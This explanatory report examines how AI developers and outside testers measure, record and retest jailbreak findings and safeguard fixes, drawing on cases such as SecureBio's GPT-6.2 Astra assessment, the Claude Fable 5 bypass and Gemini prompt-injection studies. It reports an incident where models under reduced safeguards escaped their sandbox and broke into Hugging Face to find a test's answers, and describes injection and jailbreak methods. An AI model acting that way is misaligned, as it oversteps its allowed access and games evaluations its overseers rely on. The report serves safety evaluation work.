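They argue that attackers can reach the abilities behind a model's refusals by finding a jailbreak, stealing the model's files, or removing the refusals through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. Tests of the protected model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because testers never try every attack. Tests without safeguards estimate how bad things could get, but they don't show whether an ordinary criminal with an ordinary account would get any help.

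Together, the two results have different implications for an API release, where the model stays on the company's servers, than for an open-weight release, where anyone can download it.

If the model lacks dangerous capabilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues consider it likely to be safe for both kinds of release. An attacker who removed the refusals would gain little.

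A model that often complies with harmful requests may still be safe to release if it lacks dangerous capabilities. The company has learned that its safeguards are weak while the consequences are small, and it should strengthen them before building a more capable model.

A model that has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests may be suitable for an API with appropriate restrictions. The company should not release the weights, has to protect them from theft, and needs very reliable safeguards before it lets customers fine-tune the model.

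When a model has dangerous capabilities and often complies, the company should not deploy it in any form until it has better safeguards.

An experiment by Bowen and colleagues on Meta's open-weight Llama models shows why refusals offer little protection once anyone can download a model. They fine-tuned five of the models on a small dataset that included 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions before fine-tuning and 8% after. Its score on a multiple-choice chemistry test fell only from 54% to 52%.

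The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to decide what score counts as "dangerous". A company can move its model into a safer category without changing the model by setting the threshold just above the model's score.

### The 2025 demonstration

Bowen and colleagues also tried their scheme on four older models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the deployed models as a stand-in. To estimate capability, they gave the models roughly 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them.

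GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, and the compliance test used the 39 that another AI model, Llama Guard, classified as unsafe. An automated grader then assessed whether each model had helped.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

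If 60% accuracy is the limit for acceptable knowledge, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 might be suitable for an API, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four might be suitable for deployment, but GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning about its successors. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call their thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary and say that their study was not a formal safety evaluation.

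Thirty-nine questions are enough to separate GPT-4o from the other models. If it complied with 20, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 66%. For a model that complied with 6, the interval runs from about 7% to 30%. But the sample is too small to rank the other three models, or to establish that a model with 15% compliance is really below the 20% threshold. These intervals also account only for random sampling error. All the questions came from one chemistry dataset, and GPT-4o may have been less inclined to refuse requests it had worded itself. Some of the questions may also not have been very dangerous. One published example asks how to speed up the hydrolysis of the nerve agent VX, a reaction that disposal plants use to destroy it.

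Using multiple-choice scores to stand in for capability has a more basic problem. The Llama results suggest that refusals have little effect on these scores, which supports using deployed models, but Bowen and colleagues describe the scores as a lower bound on what an unprotected model can do. The high score for o1 is therefore a reason to worry, but the low scores for Claude and Gemini don't establish that either was harmless, because better prompting or tools might have revealed more capability. This makes the suggestion that those two might be safe as open-weight models the weakest part of the demonstration. The results still support the more modest conclusion that neither knowledge scores nor compliance rates could stand in for the other, since GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores but very different compliance rates.

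### Is one measurement enough for a safety case?

Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that developers run these tests to support a safety case, which needs only one good argument. A company might show either that its model can't cause serious harm even without safeguards, so refusals don't matter, or that the protected model reliably refuses, whatever its hidden capabilities. Once either argument succeeds, more testing seems wasteful.

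They reply that evaluations should also inform a company's strategy. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows a developer whether its safeguards are likely to work on a dangerous one. The developer can also measure the capability behind a model's strong refusals, and so plan for when somebody gets past them.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because a developer may have good reason to gather strategic information that it doesn't need to justify today's release. For a model that is harmless, the objection seems right. It is much less convincing when the developer relies on refusals. That argument for safety depends on attackers not finding a way past the refusals, and nobody can say how reliable the refusals must be without knowing what attackers would get if they succeeded. So a developer should rarely skip testing the model without safeguards, though it can sometimes skip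 testing it with them.

Bowen and colleagues designed their proposal to address misuse by people. They accept that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives its developers, which would need other kinds of evaluation.

### The risk of making a helpful-only model

A model that refuses nothing is dangerous to keep. Bowen and colleagues discuss this risk briefly and think strong security and restricted access can deal with it. They were mainly concerned about who might get hold of the model, but in July 2026 the models themselves caused the trouble.

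OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and left the production classifiers off to measure their maximum capability. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package server. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

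These were not fully helpful-only models, and OpenAI also blames flaws in their training. But the missing protections mattered. OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Outside testers face the same danger, as OpenAI has described separate incidents at two testing partners in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards.

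Developers can reduce this risk and still measure the baseline. A classifier that blocks answers would spoil a test of what the model can do, but a stronger sandbox or a monitor that alerts a person need not change the model's score. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

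### Labelling the baseline

Vague labels have made published baselines hard to interpret. Anthropic tested whether "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could help with weapons, but Bowen and colleagues point out that it never specified how often such a model refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused, so a poor score could have meant either that they lacked the skill or that they declined the task.

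Bowen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own models. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, but their "helpful" version of Llama 3.3 70B still refused 21% of the dangerous chemistry questions, compared with 5% of the prompts in AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests. Developers should measure the remaining refusal rate on the same test they use for the comparison, because a low rate on another test is weak evidence of a low rate on that one.

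A label should begin with the checkpoint, the exact saved version of the model, and how it relates to the model on sale. SecureBio, for example, says it had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with biological content filtering disabled. The label should also list the active safeguards, as STREAM recommends, including any trained refusals and system prompt instructions. It should cover the tools and surrounding software too, because they can change a model's behaviour as well as its ability.

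The invented company could label its 30% result like this: "We tested the March 3 release checkpoint with the request filter off and the trained refusals and standard system prompt unchanged. The model had web search but no other tools. Of 200 attempts, it refused 128, gave unusable answers to 12 and gave usable instructions in 60." The label shows readers that refusals were the model's main protection. When the model did answer, it gave usable instructions in 60 of 72 cases (83%), which is a good reason to worry about anyone who gets past both the refusals and the filter.

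## Recording a finding, its fix and the retest

The invented company's label describes the system before the fix. A reader also needs to follow the finding from there to the retest, often through documents that different people wrote weeks apart. This is easiest when each finding has a single record, with the same ten fields in every record.

| Field | Entry for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|
| System version | March 3 release checkpoint with its standard system prompt and web search |
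| Active safeguards | Trained refusals before the fix; trained refusals and the request filter after it |
| Number of attempts | 200 before the fix and the same 200 after it |
| Success rule | A chemist judges that an untrained person could follow the answer |
| Severity | High, because one success could lead to a death |
| Fix | A classifier that reads each request separately; no change to the model |
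| Dates | Found March 5, filter added March 12, retest March 14 |
| Retest result | 6 successes (3%), down from 60 (30%) |
| Tester | The company's own red team, both times |
| Status | Retested; public chatbot cleared for release, unfiltered version on hold until retraining |

Testers can record most of this in a few minutes while they work. It may be impossible to reconstruct a month later, when the old version is gone and the tester has moved to another project.

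### Fields that are easy to get wrong

The version field should record the model's settings as well as the company's label. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biological evaluations that counts settings as part of the system under test. Settings alone can change a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, which is how much thinking the model does on a problem, because one number would hide the variation.

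Testers sometimes don't know which model they are testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system that passes some risky-looking requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that professional testers could not readily tell which of the two had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published for Fable would have been Opus's score.

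Outside testers can't see which version the developer ships. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment and reported results for the one it understood to be the launch candidate. The version field is useful to customers only if the developer later confirms that it released that checkpoint or lists what it changed.

The safeguards field needs a prominent entry for each round of testing. In the abstract of its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, next to the description of the test, AISI stated that it had disabled the cyber safeguards.

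People can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded because they define success differently. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a real jailbreak has to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny seems to have counted getting past the model's refusals as success. Both sides could be right, under their own rules, about the answers that did come from Fable 5. A written rule would at least have shown readers that this part of the dispute was about what counts as success.

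Test dates matter more than they would for ordinary software. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so some of the invented company's improvement between March 5 and March 14 could have come from something other than the filter. If the company still has the old configuration, it can run the old and new systems side by side on the day of the retest. Dating each result also lets readers see whether a retest came before the last change to the model.

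The tester should rate the severity of a finding before work on the fix starts. A developer that has spent a week on a patch, or has a launch date to meet, has reasons to decide that the problem was never serious. The developer can revise the rating later, as long as the record keeps the original rating and the reason for the change.

"Mitigated" is too vague for the status field. More useful entries would be "open", "changed but not retested", "retested", "accepted" (when the developer has decided to live with the risk) and "reopened". OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran regression tests, which repeat attacks from earlier testing periods to check that they haven't started working again. These are good procedures, but readers would need a status for each jailbreak to see which ones had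 been retested.

The record can also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026 and later added a passage about further attacks by an automated red team, marked "Added August 3, 2026". A developer could update the status of a finding in the same way.

### SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates how much of a record an outside tester can publish. On October 30, 2026, four days after it received access, SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings, including that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared on the DNA screening test. SecureBio received updated launch-candidate configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published a summary on December 2.

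These dates show that OpenAI knew about the problem 18 days before the release, and that SecureBio finished retesting before customers got the model. Without the dates, a reader of the December summary might have assumed that OpenAI launched the model first and fixed the problem afterwards.

SecureBio tested the early and updated variants with the classifiers off, a railfree (helpful-only) variant, and three configurations with full production safeguards. In those three configurations, the refusals came from system-level blocks.

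The railfree variant's score on the screening-evasion test helps rate the severity of the finding. The variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. If the model had scored close to zero, the missing refusals would have mattered much less, because it would have had little screening-evasion ability for refusals to restrict.

The early variant's refusal rate of 2.1% means there were at least 47 requests, since one refusal in 46 would round to 2.2%. Even with 47, a change from one refusal to all 47 is far too large to be chance, provided that the requests were reasonably independent. SecureBio's separate technical report details its methods and limitations, and includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations.

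The success rule had to cover more than whether the model refused, because the early variant sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the help could still transfer to harmful inputs. A developer that counted only answers containing dangerous material would have recorded some of these as safe. A third category for such answers, alongside refusals and full compliance, would have let readers count them either way.

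The fix is the least clear part of the case. SecureBio says the variants it assessed shared an underlying checkpoint but had different safeguard configurations. If this includes the updated variant, OpenAI restored the refusals without switching to a newly trained checkpoint. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could make the model's refusals more conservative for users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It may have used something similar here, but that is a guess. Whether the fix was a setting or a new checkpoint matters for judging how durable it is, because OpenAI can relax a setting for some groups of users.

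#### What OpenAI's system card adds

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to his summary, OpenAI saw both new models, Astra and the smaller Sol, become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI reported this plainly, and considers the problem partly mitigated.

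This could be OpenAI's account of the problem SecureBio found, since the timing and the kind of change both fit. But the statement concerns two models, whereas SecureBio assessed Astra. It is also about resistance to jailbreaks, whereas SecureBio found that the model had mostly stopped refusing on a particular test. OpenAI might have found a separate problem through its own red teaming and fixed both at once. The statement in the overview doesn't name a tester or test, or give a rate from before or after the change. It confirms that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals after something got worse, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI disclosed SecureBio's finding.

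A shared reference number would solve this. Software companies and security researchers already use public identifiers, called CVE numbers, to make sure they mean the same flaw. If SecureBio had given its finding a number on October 30, OpenAI could have cited it in the card without repeating any sensitive detail.

### The Claude Fable 5 bypass

The other case involved much higher stakes for the developer, and there is much less public evidence about the fix. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

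Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and a second model on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

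Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the Amazon researchers had described. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost three weeks after Anthropic withdrew it.

#### The missing numbers

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but its account doesn't include the success rate before the fix, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It would be large if the technique had worked almost every time, and much smaller if it had worked in 5% of attempts and the Amazon researchers had simply kept trying.

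The account doesn't give the number of attempts either. Even if Anthropic saw no successes after the fix, it would have needed about 300 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the true blocking rate was above 99%. With 100 attempts and no successes, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 97%.

It is also unclear how Anthropic scored the cases that got through. Anthropic says that the model may still answer on rare occasions, but with too little detail to be useful to an attacker. Readers can't tell whether anyone checked each of those answers or how much detail Anthropic would have considered useful.

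Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate from before or after the change. Its description would fit an increase from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 15%, which programmers would experience very differently. The admission is still valuable because readers might otherwise have assumed that the fix had no drawbacks.

The strongest outside evidence is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested both the old and new safeguards, as a fix comparison requires. However, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards "are extraordinarily strong". This praise covers both sets of safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on the old system. It also isn't clear whether CAISI repeated the Amazon technique or tested the safeguards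 more generally. Separate figures from CAISI for each version would have been more useful.

#### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed none of the capabilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. Many of the weaker models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker has to get through this safety margin before reaching anything dangerous. In its view, the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

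This is a good argument about the answers the Amazon researchers obtained, because an attacker gains little by getting help from Fable 5 that a widely available model also gives. It is a weaker argument about the technique, because somebody else might have used the same method to ask for more. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it prompted the weaker models. Readers need to know whether those models got any hints, because confirming a flaw in a known location is much easier than finding it in a large body of code.

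The argument also makes the 99% figure harder to interpret. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the answers were harmless, but it means that a "blocked" request may still be answered by another model. The success rule in the record should specify whether an answer from the fallback model counts.

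Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but its post doesn't include Amazon's opinion of the argument. The government's decisions don't show whether it accepted the argument. Officials imposed the controls when they learned of the bypass and lifted them after Anthropic had built the new classifier, so either the comparison with weaker models or the fix could have persuaded them. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

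The two cases compare as follows in the ten fields.

| Field | GPT-6.2 Astra, from SecureBio | Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Early and updated pre-release variants | Public model, before and after the new classifier |
| Active safeguards | Biological classifiers off in both | Production safeguards in both |
| Number of attempts | At least 47, judging by the 2.1% | Not given |
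| Success rule | Whether the model refuses | "Blocked", with no definition |
| Severity | Most consequential finding of the assessment | Minor, within the safety margin |
| Fix | Updated variant from OpenAI | New classifier for the reported behaviour |
| Dates | Reported October 30, update November 6, final report November 13 | Export order June 12, fix announced June 30 |
| Retest result | Refusals rose from 2.1% to 100% | Over 99% blocked, with no earlier rate |
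| Tester | SecureBio, both times | Amazon found it; CAISI tested old and new safeguards |
| Status | Retested before release | Back in service July 1; work on false positives continues |

SecureBio recorded the result more fully, but Anthropic gave a better description of the fix. A developer and an outside tester could easily have supplied both if they had agreed in advance on which fields to record.

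### Withholding dangerous detail

The dangerous parts of a record are usually the prompts and answers, and sometimes the details of exactly how the fix works. A developer can keep these parts in a restricted annex and publish the rest.

OpenAI withheld more than that in a biological red-teaming exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account. Two experts in pandemic science used a railfree version of the model in a secure setting to test whether simple, open-ended prompts would draw out sensitive information about biological threats. OpenAI decided that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas, so it instead quoted the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

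Keeping the ideas secret was clearly sensible, because even a description of a failed attempt might have pointed somebody in a useful direction. But OpenAI could probably have reported how many hours the experts spent, how many prompts they tried and how they rated the answers without revealing any biology. The hours matter because "shows weakness" is a more convincing finding after two weeks of work than after two hours.

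#### Threshold results

If an exact rate seems too sensitive, a developer can report whether it was above or below a threshold. The invented company might say that the attack succeeded in more than 25% of attempts before the filter and fewer than 5% after it. It should choose the thresholds before testing, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever make the result look best, and it should give one for before the fix and one for after. Anthropic's "over 99%" is a threshold result for the new classifier, and it would have been far more informative with an equally rough figure for the old safeguards.

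Thresholds hide differences that matter when an attacker can try many times. A success rate reported as "fewer than 5%" could be zero or 4.9%, and at 4.9% an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. For severe risks, the developer should give the exact figure to a regulator or an outside tester, even if the public gets only the threshold.

#### Redacted examples

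A redacted example can help show readers what the testers counted as a success, which percentages alone don't show. The invented company could explain that the tester claimed to have a professional reason for asking, that the chatbot named the ingredients and gave amounts and steps, and that the chemist judged the answer usable. It would remove the substance, the amounts and the wording of the request. It could add that in the retest, the filter stopped the same request before the model saw it.

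The company should mark each cut and describe the kind of material it removed, for example with "Two sentences removed: quantities" instead of a black bar. Choosing examples at random, as the EU Code requires for the samples in a Model Report, keeps the company from showing only its mildest failures. Someone other than the author should also check the text before publication, because details that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. NTI's working group requires such a review before it circulates its work, even though the group uses only public information and non-operational discussion.

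Some details need to stay secret only for a while. A weakness that still works is much more useful to an attacker than one the developer has fixed, so the developer can tell a regulator at once and publish the description after the retest.

#### Outside testers who confirm the retest

When the public can't see the evidence, the best substitute is for an independent tester to examine it and publish a conclusion. The tester needs access to the withheld prompts and answers, and to the system before and after the fix. A tester who sees only the fixed system can confirm that it now resists the attack, but has to rely on the developer's account of the original failure.

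A claim that testing was independent also needs some evidence. In its principles for model assessments, SecureBio promises to disclose whether it received funding, to refuse any funding that depends on the results, and to keep control of its methods. It also promises to say publicly when it had too little access to assess something properly. Anthropic has committed to giving government partners the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that they can test them independently. Those tests would be more useful to everyone else if the partners could publish even a few numbers.

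A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the restricted annex, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, but a regulator who later receives the annex can use it to confirm that nobody has rewritten them since the hash was published.

The outside tester's statement can be short. For the invented chatbot, it might read: "We read all 200 prompts, including the parts that the company withheld. On March 20, we ran them on the March 3 checkpoint with the filter off and then on. Using the company's success rule, we counted 57 successes with the filter off and 8 with it on. The company paid for our time but had no control over this statement." Small differences from the company's counts of 60 and 6 are expected, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

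## Testing whether a fix works beyond the reported attack

The outside tester in the invented example ran the same 200 prompts with the filter off and then on, and confirmed that most of them no longer worked. But a real attacker can change the prompts. Developers can find out how much this helps the attacker by running four kinds of retest, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Retest | What the testers do | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
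|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeat the reported attack unchanged | The fix stops that attack | A small change might get past it |
| Variants | Reword the attack, translate it or use it for another harmful request | The fix doesn't depend on the exact wording | The developer may have built the fix from the same variants |
| Held-out attacks | Use attacks of the same kind that nobody used in building the fix | The fix carries over to unfamiliar attacks of that kind | Nobody aimed these attacks at the fix |
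| Adaptive retest | Attack the system knowing about the fix and trying to get around it | These attackers mostly failed in the time they had | Better attackers, or the same ones with another week, might succeed |

### Replaying the reported attack

Every developer should start with a replay, because it is cheap and a fix that fails it has plainly failed. A good result is weak evidence, though. The invented company's filter may simply recognise the wording of the 200 prompts, in which case it blocks every reported attack and leaves the weakness in place. (The 99% that Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 classifier is also a figure for the reported technique.)

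Testing a fix against old attacks can be misleading, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The agent then follows those instructions instead of its user's. In the tests, the hidden instructions told Gemini to send the attacker private data from the user's conversation, such as a passport number.

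Google trained Gemini 2.5 on many examples of these attacks, paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues then tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against the older Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which looks like a very good fix.

They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often these attacks stole a passport number through the email tool, which Google had included in the training, and through the calendar tool, which it had left out.

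| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| C | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%, but the strongest attack on the calendar tool worked almost as well as before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was.

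The study can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability probably helped two of the attack methods, in which case the training may have been more effective than the table suggests. They also tested the models without the other protections in Google's products, so the rates don't apply to those products.

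### Trying variants

Testers can write variants of the reported attack by hand or have a language model write thousands of them. Developers also use variants to build fixes, so it is easy to end up testing a fix on the same variants used to build it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this approach. The researchers gave their defences as little as one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then made up to 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks, and the researchers used the results to build five defences for three models of the time, including GPT-4o.

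The best defence was a classifier retrained to check incoming requests. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on modified strategies that it had not seen in training. Most of this reduction depended on the generated variants. Across both sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the variants, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used as many as they could.

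Another defence blocked requests that matched certain text patterns. Given one example of each original strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect than the classifier did when the strategies changed. I would expect this of a fix that recognises the form of an attack rather than its purpose. A developer that tested only the original strategies would have thought the two defences were closer in quality than they were.

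These results are encouraging about how far a quick fix can generalise, but Peng and colleagues chose the modified strategies before they knew how each defence would behave. They note that attackers who learned how the response system worked might design attacks to get around it, and they left that question for later research.

### Using held-out attacks

Held-out attacks give a fairer test because nobody used them to build or tune the fix. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used them to test two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. A language model wrote the training examples to fit a list of rules about what to allow and block.

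The held-out set contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

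This is a good safeguard comparison because it reports the benefit and both drawbacks for the same system. One weakness is that Sharma and colleagues set the blocking thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks the classifiers caught in the test dataset. If they used the held-out attempts to set the thresholds, the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

Developers should also specify what they held out of training. Google kept the calendar tool out of Gemini's training, but used the same attack methods to produce the training examples and the tests. The calendar results therefore show how well the training carried over to a new tool. Shi and colleagues say they can't quantify how well it protects against attack methods they didn't use.

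### Adaptive retests

Adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that scored well on fixed tests, so an adaptive retest should count for more than the other three. It also requires the most preparation, because the attackers need to know what they are attacking. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately. Few criminals would know that much, but a criminal might be able to work on an attack for many more months.

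A developer should still replay the old attacks. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, older attacks developed against the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defended model. The researchers suspect that some defences made new attacks harder to find without making the model much safer.

#### Which system the attackers faced

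Sharma and colleagues also ran a two-month contest to break an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it between them. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but none of them found one.

But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product nearly useless. The contest participants never attacked the later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. A reader who remembers "3,000 hours" and "0.38%" from the paper could easily think both figures describe the same system.

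The contest also exposed a software error that let the product keep sending up to 128 tokens (fragments of text) after a classifier had flagged the answer. This error made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifiers alone would not have found the error, which is a good reason to run at least one retest on the complete product.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public demo of a system that used the newer method. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody had passed all eight after five days, and Anthropic could have reported that result if the demo had ended then. Over the next two days, four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

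Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test. In real use, it would have tried to fix each weakness as it appeared. Doing so during the test would have been better for safety, but the results would have been harder to compare because later participants would have faced a different system from earlier ones.

#### From individual attacks to the underlying weakness

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up that describes a much deeper fix, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack the earlier type of system again. They found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", their term for attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions.

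Anthropic's researchers traced the problem behind those 13 attacks to the design, in which one classifier judged the request and another judged the answer without seeing the request. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, rather than training the pair to recognise the 13 attacks. They then looked for ways to run the new classifier with less computation. People attacked each new version.

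| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap first check, then full check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

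The fall in cost is impressive, and I see nothing in the method to make me doubt it. The gain in security is harder to judge. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, the payments to attackers and the underlying Claude models also changed between some of the rounds. The counts alone don't establish that the final version is more secure than the old pair, but I think it probably is, mainly because the researchers corrected an identifiable flaw in the design.

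The zero in the third row covers only the paid programme, where no participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version held out for an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, which is useful to know but does not show that it is unbreakable.

The refusal rates could also mislead. The final version refused 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the old pair in Cunningham and colleagues' own tests. However, they contrast the final version with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look much larger, at more than sevenfold. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

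#### Counting successes

In the invented company's adaptive retest, 16 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 8%. That rate includes the attempts attackers made while they were still learning what worked. Suppose they failed 180 times, discovered that they could split the question over several messages, and then succeeded in 16 of their last 20 attempts. Anybody who already knew this method would have an 80% chance of success. The company should report how long the attackers took to find their best attack and how often it worked once they had it. Shi and colleagues similarly reported the success rate of the best attack that each method produced.

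Automated attackers make it practical to repeat adaptive tests after every change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Instructions hidden in emails, webpages and other material had an average success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests. The second figure is more relevant to a customer whose agent reads strangers' emails.

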